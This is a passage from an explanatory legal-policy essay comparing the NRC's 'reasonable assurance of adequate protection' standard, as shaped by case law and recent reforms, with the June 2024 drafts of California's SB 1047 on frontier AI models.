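Recent reforms have not changed the wording of the standard. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 to speed up nuclear licensing, kept the adequate-protection requirement but made the NRC revise its mission statement. According to a May 2026 release from the NRC (2026), the January 2025 version keeps the focus on safety and security but also includes the agency's role in enabling nuclear technology.

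Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directs the NRC to change its regulations, since an executive order cannot amend the Act. The NRC must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months and adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments deal with "credible, realistic risks". It must also reconsider two principles of radiation protection. The first is the linear no-threshold model, under which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. The second is the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), under which operators must go below the legal dose limits as far as is reasonable, taking cost into account.

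The biggest finished change is Part 53, a new and optional set of licensing rules that the NRC published in March 2026. It relies heavily on risk assessment, whereas the older rules prescribe specific features. The NRC's *Part 53* explains, for example, that applicants no longer have to meet the single failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work when any one component fails. They can also put a reactor in a densely populated place based on an assessment comparing the risks to society with the benefits.

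Part 53 has its own safety criteria, but they do not set a general number for adequate safety. *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, which CustomsMobile reproduces online, requires reliable equipment, several layers of defense and a comprehensive analysis of risk to the public for events outside the standard set of design accidents. Earlier drafts of this section included the 1986 health objectives, but the final version does not.

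The agency's broad rewrite, proposed in July 2026, would similarly loosen the older licensing rules, on which nearly all existing plants depend. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 17 measures. Owners could use the frequencies of core damage and radioactive release to show that a change to a plant is too minor to need the NRC's approval, and could propose alternatives to fixed limits such as those on temperature, pressure and dose. Renewed licenses could run for 40 years instead of 20. The proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, estimates that the changes would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

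A second July proposal would drop ALARA but keep the current dose limits. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) points out that those limits rest on the linear no-threshold model. Part 53 had already avoided the term ALARA, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes. The executive order called for final rules by November 2026, but in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance expected both July proposals to become final in February 2027.

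The NRC's lists of major provisions for Part 53 and the July licensing proposal do not include a definition of adequate protection. The July proposal does define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", and draft guidance would set numerical thresholds for sorting accidents into such groups. This would add more numbers to nuclear regulation, but they would determine how strictly a plant must guard against a particular accident, not how safe it must be overall. The agency also repeats its old phrase, saying its new alternatives would continue to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

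The level of safety can still change, because compliance with the regulations is presumed to provide adequate protection, so changing the regulations changes what counts as adequate. An applicant under Part 53 whose design would fail the single failure criterion gets the same presumption as an older plant that meets it. The NRC holds that its broader assessment of risk achieves the safety objectives without the criterion. It may well be right, and a rule written for large water-cooled reactors may add little to the safety of a small one with a different coolant. But the agency has made a new judgment about what is adequate, which the wording of the standard does not show.

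### Can cost come back in unseen?

The relabeling that the Union of Concerned Scientists feared in the 1980s could allow politics, as well as cost, to influence what counts as adequate protection. An official who wants reactors built more cheaply or quickly can require less protection and call it adequate.

An early example is Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*). At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission still promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. In 1956 its chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the commission had not finished its safety review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the commission issued the construction permit anyway. Part of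 the fuel later melted, without any release of radiation.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that political pressure on the NRC has returned in a different form. A February 2025 executive order gave the White House budget office oversight of rulemaking at independent agencies, including the NRC. Executive Order 14300 then set licensing deadlines that apply whether or not a design has a safety record, and told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf think both departments have a stake in building reactors quickly, partly to power AI data centers. They also object that the second order called the linear no-threshold model and ALARA unscientific, which contradicts the long-standing view of the main international radiation bodies, and offered no alternative.

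They wrote before the NRC published its proposals, which only partly support their argument. The NRC would drop ALARA but keep the dose limits and the model behind them. Because ALARA always took cost into account, the agency could argue that it went beyond the minimum for adequate protection and could be removed. Their point about independence has held up better. According to the NRC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the White House's regulatory review office decides which NRC rules count as significant. The NRC also labels every rule listed there "deregulatory" except the annual fee rule, and expects each of the deregulatory rules to save money. An outsider might therefore suspect that cost has lowered the minimum. This evidence doesn't prove it, and without a written definition of adequate protection, the suspicion is hard to confirm or dispel.

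Reformers have a different complaint, that the old system produced very few reactors. According to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, only two reactors approved under the 1989 licensing process have reached commercial operation, though construction costs were also a major reason. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* blames the practice of applying rules written for large water-cooled reactors to new designs, which causes delay without a clear gain in safety. Longstreth and colleagues also favor reform and would have the NRC assess whether ALARA is worth keeping. But they warn of "a real risk of overcorrection" and recommend narrow adjustments, because the public may stop supporting nuclear power if it stops trusting the regulator.

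They also describe inspectors using their discretion to demand too much. In 1994 several utilities commissioned a study of the NRC, and it found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. The utilities paid for the study, so its findings call for some skepticism, but the agency's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on what mattered most for safety. A vague standard can cost plant owners money for little benefit as easily as it can leave people nearby with too little protection.

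The best defense of leaving adequate protection undefined is that knowledge changes. If Congress had written the risk estimates of 1975 into law, the standard would have rested on a study that overlooked earthquakes. Because the NRC had no number to amend, it could decide within a year of Fukushima that plants needed more protection. A number would also not keep cost out of the decision, because someone, usually the owner at first, has to estimate whether a plant meets it, and a few generous assumptions about pumps and operators can change the result substantially.

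This defense works better for 2012 than for 2019, because by 2019 the hazard estimates had changed and the majority still declined to make every plant prepare for the new ones. Better knowledge alone also can't settle what is adequate. Guerra and Khlaaf cite the engineer Chauncey Starr, a founder of risk analysis, who held that how much risk to accept depends on public values as well as on science. A seismologist can estimate how often a severe earthquake will strike a plant, but when the commissioners call the plant adequate, they are also judging whether once in 10,000 years is too often.

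The strongest objection to the vagueness is that the NRC does not have to say whether each requirement is part of adequate protection, which it could do while keeping its discretion. The backfit rule requires something similar when the NRC imposes a change without a cost test, since it must document which exception applies. But the rule does not apply when the NRC relaxes a requirement and lets owners choose whether to use the looser version, because that is not a backfit. The NRC must still give reasons for the new rule, but it need not say whether the old requirement was part of adequate protection or an extra that was no longer worth the money, which is what a reader would most want to know about the single failure criterion and ALARA.

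## Reasonable assurance: how sure the nuclear regulator must be

Even with an exact definition of adequate protection, the NRC could not directly observe whether a plant provides it. The agency must judge from drawings, calculations, test results and the records of other reactors how the plant would behave in accidents that may never happen. Reasonable assurance is how convinced the NRC must be that the plant provides adequate protection before it issues a license. The standard has no numerical threshold, and in 2009 the commissioners declined to set one.

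### The same words before and after construction

A company that follows the two-step licensing process needs a finding of reasonable assurance twice, first before construction, when the design may be unfinished. Under section 50.35 of the regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, the applicant must have described the proposed design and its main safety features. Any missing information must be of a kind that can reasonably wait, and there must be a research program for any safety feature that still needs research. The NRC must then find reasonable assurance that the open safety questions will be resolved by the time construction ends, and that the plant can operate at the site "without undue risk". The construction permit does not approve the safety of any particular feature unless the applicant requests and receives that approval.

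The NRC makes the finding for an operating license, under the eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*, when a plant is substantially complete. By then it must have the full safety analysis and judge the final design, so it can no longer accept a promise of future research. The optional Part 53 rules keep both the formula for construction permits (Syfert's copy of *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333*) and the one for operation (the eCFR). When Congress created combined licenses, it also required the NRC to determine that there is "reasonable assurance" that the plant will be built and run in conformity with its license (OpenJurist's *42 USC 2235*).

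The wording is nearly identical at the two stages, but the supporting evidence differs. In the 1950s this difference led to a lawsuit over whether the regulator could let a company build a reactor that the regulator was not yet ready to call safe.

### Power Reactor: permission to build, but not to run

The lawsuit reached the Supreme Court as the first contested licensing case under the 1954 Act. It concerned Fermi 1, a reactor about 35 miles from Detroit. Fermi 1 was a breeder, designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The regulator issued the construction permit in 1956 despite its own safety committee's doubts, and three unions, representing electrical, auto and paper workers, objected.

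After long hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the permit in 1959. It found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It also admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It expected research to settle that question before the plant started up. The commission said it would require a different degree of assurance for operation than it was accepting for construction.

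The unions argued that the commission had to be as sure before construction as before operation, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 1960. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with two dissents, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied first on the Act's two-step sequence. The Act requires a finding of adequate protection before operation but does not specify what the regulator must find before construction. The commission had filled that gap with a regulation requiring "information sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" about a general type of reactor for a construction permit, and reasonable assurance about the final design for an operating license. The Court thought the commission had good reason to distinguish the two, because reactor technology was changing fast and engineers might solve a problem while building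 the plant. It also gave weight to the inaction of the congressional committee overseeing the commission, which had known about the practice for years and had never suggested changing it.

The majority said the commission's provisional finding had to address whether the reactor could eventually run safely, not just whether it could be built safely. But the commission could postpone its definitive judgment because the permit did not allow anyone to run the reactor. A reactor that has never operated contains none of the radioactive waste that makes an accident dangerous, so a mistaken provisional finding would not endanger the people of Detroit before the commission had reviewed the reactor's safety again.

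The unions' best argument was that once the company had spent the money to build the plant, the commission would feel obliged to let the reactor run. They put the cost at $45 million, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960). The appeals judges had shared the unions' fear and, in the opinion as Justia reproduces it, thought it "plainly probable, in a high degree," that a construction permit would lead to an operating license.

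Before the U.S. Supreme Court, the government and the company conceded that the commission had no authority to consider the investment when it decided on the operating license, and the majority relied on that concession. The Court wrote that the company had known from the start that it was building at its own risk and that "all its funds may go for naught". This makes sense because a company's spending is not evidence that its reactor is safe.

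The majority also listed the checks still to come. The company had to file a full report on the reactor's hazards, the safety committee had to report publicly, and the unions could contest the license at a hearing and then in court. Even a licensed reactor would have to reach full power in stages, with a hearing at each one.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe this would work. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". He read the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction. His legal argument was the weaker one, because the Act plainly has the regulator make a further finding after construction. But his prediction about officials is hard to dismiss. A ban on considering money works only if officials can put the money out of their minds, and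 nobody can check whether they have. In a 1979 case about a plant in Porter County, Indiana, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the pressure to license a finished plant might have "practical force in some instances", but refused to presume that the regulator would neglect its duty.

### Courts reject a demand for certainty

In *Power Reactor*, the Court had called the finding for operation "definitive", which could be read to mean close to certain. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued for that reading in *Nader v. Ray* (1973), a suit about emergency core cooling systems, which are meant to flood a reactor with water if its normal coolant escapes. The commission had adopted interim criteria for these systems in 1971. Because experts were still criticizing the systems at an ongoing hearing, Nader argued that a plant's compliance with the criteria was not a "definitive finding of safety". The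 federal trial court disagreed, holding that the essential legal test was "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (Environmental Law Reporter 1973). On this view, a finding is definitive if the regulator makes it on the complete design, even if some doubt remains.

Nader also lost in the D.C. Circuit, in *Nader v. NRC* (1975). A 1980 law review article, *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, cites that decision for the rule that people who challenge a particular agency action usually cannot attack the underlying regulations in the same case. An opponent who thinks a regulation leaves too much doubt must therefore normally object when the agency writes it, which may be years before anyone proposes a plant nearby.

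In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), a challenge to the license of the Maine Yankee plant, the D.C. Circuit went further and held that the Act does not require absolute assurance, which no technology could provide. According to the 1980 article, the court also held that the agency need not speculate about dangers beyond current data and technology, and that only clear evidence of actual danger obliges it to respond. The holding on absolute assurance seems unavoidable, but the other two are more debatable, because a new technology produces little data and its opponents will seldom have clear evidence before an accident.

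*North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976) concerned a geological fault found under a half-built nuclear plant in Virginia. The agency concluded that the fault did not make the site unsafe, but opponents wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. The D.C. Circuit held that reasonable assurance does not require such proof.

### Who has to prove what

The company that wants a license bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end of a hearing. But the company has to answer an objection only after an opponent has produced enough evidence to make it plausible on its face. At one hearing, opponents showed that a trough for catching leaks had deteriorated in the past and argued that the company should have to prove this wouldn't happen again. The commissioners replied that past damage alone did not make a case that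 the trough would deteriorate again, so the company had nothing to rebut.

The company must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its version of the facts must be more likely than not. The same standard applies when the NRC brings an enforcement case, but the agency then bears the burden of proof. The NRC's *Degree of Proof Necessary in a Regulatory Enforcement Action*, a staff summary of a 1981 legal memorandum, notes that this standard is less demanding than the criminal one. It adds that the commission could probably require stronger proof in especially grave cases, though it doesn't have to.

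The preponderance standard does not mean the NRC could license a plant with a 51 percent chance of being safe, because preponderance applies to the proof that a plant meets a requirement, while reasonable assurance applies to the plant's safety. Suppose a pipe must be able to carry twice the pressure it would face in an accident. The company must prove that it more likely than not can. If the company is wrong, the pipe may still be able to carry 1.8 times the pressure, and would survive the accident. Much of the assurance comes from the margin in the requirement, rather than from the strength of the proof that the pipe meets it.

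That protection depends on the margin, however. If the pipe had to withstand only the expected pressure, proof that it more likely than not could do so would leave nearly an even chance of failure.

The October 2026 rule on reusing Energy Department and military work makes the proof easier to assemble. The NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

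### Oyster Creek and the 95 percent question

The NRC's commissioners gave their clearest account of reasonable assurance in *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (CLI-09-07, 2009). The company wanted to run the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for another 20 years. The reactor sits inside a steel shell that must stay intact in an accident, and in the 1980s the company had found that damp sand was corroding the shell's outer surface. It removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy. Six citizens' groups argued that the company's plan to measure the steel's thickness every four years was not enough.

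The shell had to average at least 0.736 inch thick in the corroded region, enough to withstand twice the stress of the accident that engineers had assumed. The NRC's licensing board, the panel of judges that heard the evidence in 2007, assumed that the steel was 0.800 inch thick throughout the region, although the averages at nearly all the company's measuring points were higher. That left a margin of 0.064 inch. The board expected no significant further corrosion, but calculated that the steel would lose at most 0.0035 inch a year, or 0.014 inch in the four years between measurements, and found reasonable assurance on that basis. At that rate the margin would last about 18 years, slightly less than the new license, so the finding depended on the company continuing to measure the steel.

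The groups appealed to the commissioners, arguing that the board had confused reasonable assurance with the standard of proof and that the company should have to show with 95 percent confidence that the steel would stay above the minimum. They said that the company and the NRC staff had accepted this figure, but the commissioners found that both had testified that no rule, engineering code or industry practice required it for these measurements. The commissioners held that reasonable assurance is not equivalent to a "95% (or any other percent) confidence level". It depends on compliance with the regulations and on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case", and the company must prove compliance by a preponderance of the evidence.

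Judge Baratta, a member of the board, had joined its decision with a reservation. He thought the shell could probably carry more than twice the expected stress, but that nobody had enough information to know the actual figure. He wanted a conservative computer model of the shell in its actual condition, including the thin patches. The company had already promised a three-dimensional analysis, which the board majority called sensible but not essential to renewing the license. The commissioners upheld the renewal and told their staff to review that analysis more closely.

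One commissioner dissented in part, wanting a full inspection in 2010 instead of 2012 because the board had trusted the company's precautions and several of them had just failed. During the plant's 2008 shutdown, a coating that was supposed to keep water away from the shell had come loose, and water had reached the old sand area. Two of the five tubes that should have carried leaking water to collection bottles were lying disconnected on the floor. Inspectors also found small blisters in epoxy that the company had described to the board as in "pristine condition". The staff judged that none of this had much effect on safety.

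### Best estimate and upper bound

The 95 percent figure would matter whenever a plant's best estimate of some quantity meets the requirement but is uncertain. In an invented example, a steel wall can safely lose up to 0.300 inch of thickness, on average, to corrosion. Inspectors measure the loss at 16 randomly chosen spots and get an average of 0.260 inch. The standard deviation, which measures how much the readings vary, is 0.100 inch.

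The best estimate of the loss over the whole wall is 0.260 inch, so the wall passes. But another 16 spots would have given a slightly different average. The standard error measures that uncertainty. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, which here is 0.100 ÷ 4, or 0.025 inch. With 16 readings, the 95 percent upper bound is about 1.75 standard errors above the average:

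0.260 + (1.75 × 0.025) = 0.304 inch

A bound calculated this way will be at or above the true loss in about 95 of every 100 such surveys. The bound here is 0.304 inch, which is over the limit, so the wall fails.

| Test | Loss to compare with the 0.300 inch limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, 16 readings | 0.260 | Pass |
| 90 percent upper bound, 16 readings | 0.294 | Pass |
| 95 percent upper bound, 16 readings | 0.304 | Fail |
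| 95 percent upper bound, 64 readings with the same average and spread | 0.281 | Pass |

The wall is in the same condition in every row. A regulator that asks only whether the loss is more likely than not within the limit would accept the wall on the first 16 readings. One that requires 95 percent confidence would send the inspectors back for more. The extra readings cost money, but requiring them puts the burden of uncertainty on the company rather than the neighbors.

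### How much doubt does the phrase hide?

*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980) argues that the NRC's methods let it find reasonable assurance while leaving serious questions open. In 1977 Congress ordered the agency to keep track of unresolved safety issues, and the staff cut a list of more than a hundred down to seventeen. If a problem affected many plants, the staff could leave it to a separate proceeding, and a board could then approve a particular plant as long as the staff's reason for going ahead was at least "plausible". Opponents who raised the problem at the plant's own hearing had little chance of getting an answer. The article calls the result an "irrebuttable presumption" in favor of reasonable assurance. That exaggerates the real obstacles opponents faced, since they could still win with strong evidence about a particular plant.

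The accident at Three Mile Island supported the complaint. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The NRC had not classed that valve as safety-related, because a second valve could shut it off. Nor had it classed the second valve as safety-related, because the relief valve sat between it and the reactor's cooling water. Each judgment looked reasonable alone, but together they exempted both valves from strict review. The article argued that the agency should estimate the risk of the whole plant wherever it had enough data, and rely less on what one expert witness called "that elusive item known as 'engineering judgment'".

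Joseph Hendrie, then the NRC's chairman, told Congress in 1979 that the data and methods were not good enough for another major attempt to prove the industry's overall safety that way. That reply is now dated, and a better one is that a confidence level covers only the uncertainty included in the calculation. At Oyster Creek, a 95 percent bound on the steel's thickness would not have helped the board judge whether the coating would hold or the tubes would stay connected.

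Ninety-five percent confidence in the measurements would not have settled how thick the steel had to be, and it could have given a false impression of precision. A 2007 study by Sandia National Laboratories used a less favorable assumption about the shell's resistance to buckling than the company's analysis did. The citizens' groups used the study to argue that the minimum should be about 0.844 inch, more than the 0.800 inch the board assumed was there. The board refused to hear the argument because the groups had raised it too late. The commissioners later pointed out that the shell still met the required safety factor in Sandia's model. Whoever was right, the choice of assumption raised the groups' proposed minimum by 0.108 inch, more than the entire margin.

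The commissioners were therefore right to reject a single percentage for every safety question. But engineers can report an upper bound for what they can measure and separately list the doubts they can't quantify. The Oyster Creek board did part of this by publishing the margin, the worst corrosion rate it expected and the time between measurements, so anyone who thought 0.0035 inch a year too optimistic could redo the calculation. The phrase "reasonable assurance" did not require the board to publish those figures.

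## What SB 1047 meant by "reasonable assurance"

When Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, the phrase "reasonable assurance" applied only to a developer's written safety plan, and a stricter-sounding test applied to the model itself. An amended draft of June 5, 2024 extended the phrase to the model, but two weeks later an Assembly committee limited it to the plan and the plan's tests. The June drafts defined the phrase only by stating that it did not mean certainty.

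### The wording, draft by draft

Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) on February 7. Under that text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about its model, which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable a critical harm that would be much harder to cause without such a model. The developer had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety" and allow for what people might do to the model after training, such as removing its safeguards.

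A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's requirements, including the duties to build in a shutdown and to write a safety and security protocol, but it had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination had to write the protocol, and the bill used the phrase "reasonable assurance" in that requirement.

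| Draft | To escape most duties, a developer had to | The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that | The protocol's tests had to |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or its safeguards would prevent critical harms | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
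| June 5 | "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability | the same, except that the safeguards only had to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harms | provide reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability |
| June committee text | (no exemption) | the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | provide reasonable assurance that the model posed no such risk |

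The California Legislature's April 8 draft kept the February wording on all three points. A later April draft renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, but did not change the test. The bill therefore still contained "reasonably exclude the possibility" when the Senate passed it in May.

The change came in the Assembly, in the June 5 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). According to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, Wiener amended the bill that week to address industry groups' concerns. The new phrase sounds easier to satisfy. If a developer's tests leave a 5 percent chance that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer can hardly say it has excluded the possibility, but it might still have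 reasonable assurance. The word "reasonably" had already softened the old test, though, so the practical difference may have been small. A less conspicuous edit in the same draft probably mattered more. Safeguards no longer had to prevent critical harms, only an unreasonable risk of them, so the draft changed how much risk the bill allowed as well as how sure a developer had to be.

On June 18 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the exemption. The bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so the committee saw little sense in fully exempting some of them. The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with the risk of critical harm throughout the bill. This helped developers in one respect, because a model with a hazardous capability could still pass if good safeguards kept the risk low.

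The committee approved the amended bill by 8 votes to 0, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee followed on July 2 by 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). A July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still described a protocol that "provides reasonable assurance". The legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in August.

### What the June text required

As in the final bill, a developer had to have security measures, a way to shut the model down, and the protocol in place before training. The protocol's requirements had to be objective enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The protocol also had to cover how the tests dealt with later modifications and with the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to put senior staff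 in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. It had to send any changes within 10 business days.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess it, add safeguards, and make its actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. From 2028 the developer also needed the auditor's certificate. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

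The committee had tightened this last rule. Earlier drafts told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model, and the committee worried that this arguably meant only trying their best not to. But the amendments loosened the rule on training. The February text told developers to refrain from training a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The June text required only reasonable measures to keep models from posing such risks.

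Both the June version and the final bill required the developer to certify its compliance soon after release and then every year, but the June version required it to do so under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

### What the definition left open

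The June drafts contained this definition: "'Reasonable assurance' does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Excluding practical certainty had some effect, because a judge who wanted to read the bill strictly could not have required a developer to be all but certain. But the definition set no minimum for the assurance required, only an upper limit.

Suppose a developer hires chemists to try to get usable instructions for a nerve agent out of its model. They make 300 attempts, and every one fails. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 straight failures.

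Under the definition, the developer did not have to show that the rate was zero. The bill did not specify whether 300 failures were enough or 3,000 were needed, or whether 95 percent was the right level of confidence. These figures also apply only if real attackers resemble the hired chemists, and a determined attacker may think of something the chemists didn't.

In its April analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee had noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret. Wiener agreed to keep working on the problem. The June text still required reasonable assurance that a model posed no unreasonable risk, so a court would have had to judge separately whether the evidence was reasonable and whether the danger was.

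### The nuclear formula without the nuclear regulator

SB 1047's standard of reasonable assurance of no unreasonable risk is close to the NRC's standard of reasonable assurance of no undue risk. Neither standard gives a number for how much confidence it requires or how much risk it allows.

The nuclear terms are vague, but they are backed by detailed regulations and a presumption that a plant which follows them is safe enough. SB 1047 had neither. The Frontier Model Division could issue guidance and standards, but following them did not prove compliance under the bill. The June amendments also weakened the developer's duty to follow outside guidance. The February version required developers to "implement" all guidance the bill covered, including industry best practices. By late June, the bill required them to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, the federal standards agency NIST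 and other reputable bodies.

There was also little for such guidance to draw on. In a letter about the bill, House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations it depended on "significantly underdeveloped". That was a fair description of the field in 2024, but it is a weaker argument for waiting than it seems. The Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building Fermi 1 in 1956 while still relying on future research. This was safer than it would have been for California, because the commission kept the power to stop the reactor from running if the research went badly.

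In the early years, California would have had no power to approve or refuse a model. The Frontier Model Division would have received and reviewed protocols and certificates and advised the Attorney General. The developer would have decided for itself whether its protocol provided reasonable assurance. The auditors' certificates would have been the closest thing in the bill to an outside finding of safety.

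This arrangement also reversed the burden of proof. A nuclear company must prove its case, but under SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to prove a violation in court. If a company's tests were ambiguous and the NRC could not make its finding, it would have to refuse the license. The June text of SB 1047 banned release only "if there is an unreasonable risk", which ambiguous tests don't establish. The Attorney General would have done better to argue that the protocol was defective from the start, because tests that could be so unclear were never sufficient to provide reasonable assurance. That argument might have succeeded, but probably only after the model was already in use.

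The timing of the bill's duties resembled nuclear practice more than the timing of its enforcement did. The bill had one set of duties before training and another before release, much as the NRC makes one finding before construction and another before operation. But a half-trained model can already be worth stealing, whereas an unfinished reactor contains no radioactive waste, so the bill had good reason to require security and the ability to shut the model down before training began.

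Brookings interprets the versions of the bill before August as allowing the Attorney General to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The February text limited court orders, such as an order to delete a model, to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it did not limit penalties in this way.

Cost is the most difficult of the five questions to answer, because SB 1047 did not mention it in setting the standard. A California court could conceivably have interpreted that silence as a bar on considering cost, as the D.C. Circuit did with the Atomic Energy Act. Under the February text, judges would have had to construe the bill liberally to achieve its purposes, which could have supported that reading.

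But a court would more likely have let developers weigh cost against risk. In negligence law, "unreasonable risk" usually means a risk that is too large given the burden of reducing it, and courts normally give the phrase that meaning when it appears in a statute. The bill's opening findings also referred to securing the benefits of AI "while avoiding the most severe risks", whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had refused to count a plant's benefits when judging its safety.

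The factors that the June text listed for model jury instructions support the same reading. The Frontier Model Division was to consider, among other things, how rigorous a developer's protocol was compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully it had investigated the risks given the state of the art. None of these factors mentions cost, but comparing developers brings cost in indirectly, because what other companies do depends partly on what they are willing to pay for. The factors also concern how carefully the developer behaved, so a jury following such instructions would have been close to deciding a negligence case, even while the bill still used the words "reasonable assurance".

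### Where the phrase may have come from

Neither the drafts nor the Assembly committee's analysis gives a source for "reasonable assurance". Nuclear law is one possible source, but lawyers use the phrase in several other fields, where it has quite different implications.

Since 1976, federal law has required makers of the riskiest medical devices to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which looks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. The agency's regulations treat a device as safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. The agency can therefore approve a heart valve that kills some patients if it saves many more, whereas a nuclear plant can't be licensed on the grounds that its benefits outweigh its risks.

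Financial auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The auditing standards for US public companies describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires the companies themselves to keep internal accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances" that, for example, employees carry out transactions only as management has authorized. In 1988, Congress defined these as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The legislators who settled that wording explained that it allows a company to consider the cost of compliance.

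SB 1047 looks more like the accounting rules than like nuclear licensing. In both the bill and the accounting rules, a company writes down its controls, a senior officer signs for them, and an outside auditor checks them. Even in the February version, "reasonable assurance" applied to a written set of procedures and what would follow if the company obeyed them, as it does in internal control. But no accounting rule is about mass casualties, and "no unreasonable risk" closely resembles the nuclear phrase "no undue risk". The drafters could have had either model in mind, or neither, since "reasonable assurance" is common enough for a lawyer to use without thinking of any particular statute.

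Wherever the phrase "reasonable assurance" came from, a court could not have determined from it alone whether cost mattered, because accounting law and nuclear law use it with opposite rules on cost.

### The catch-22 about testing before training

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". Developers can find out what a model can do only by training and testing it, but the bill required them to judge its capabilities before training. The Chamber concluded that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

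The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered an earlier version of this letter in April. The bill required a developer to determine whether it could make the safety determination, but didn't require it to succeed in making it. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model once it had the security measures, shutdown capability and protocol in place. The committee expected this to be true of most developers. After training, the developer would test the model and could try again to make the determination.

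The Chamber repeated its argument in June, replacing the old phrase with the new one. The trade group Chamber of Progress made a similar claim in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, writing that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it had no hazardous capability. Both claims were wrong about the bill, because the exemption was an optional way to avoid other duties.

The objection had some basis, because the early drafts let a developer claim the exemption before training if it expected the new model to perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless. A developer spending $100 million or more on training usually hopes to beat existing models, so this exemption would seldom have helped. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found it confusing to assess a model "before it exists".

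Abolishing the exemption removed most of the problem, but the June text still required a developer to provide reasonable assurance, before training, that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. A developer could give that assurance without predicting the model's exact capabilities. The protocol could commit it to test the model at intervals during training, pause if the model showed signs of dangerous skills, and add safeguards before continuing. This approach could still fail if the tests missed a danger, and no rewording of the exemption would have fixed that.

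### Could any developer give this assurance?

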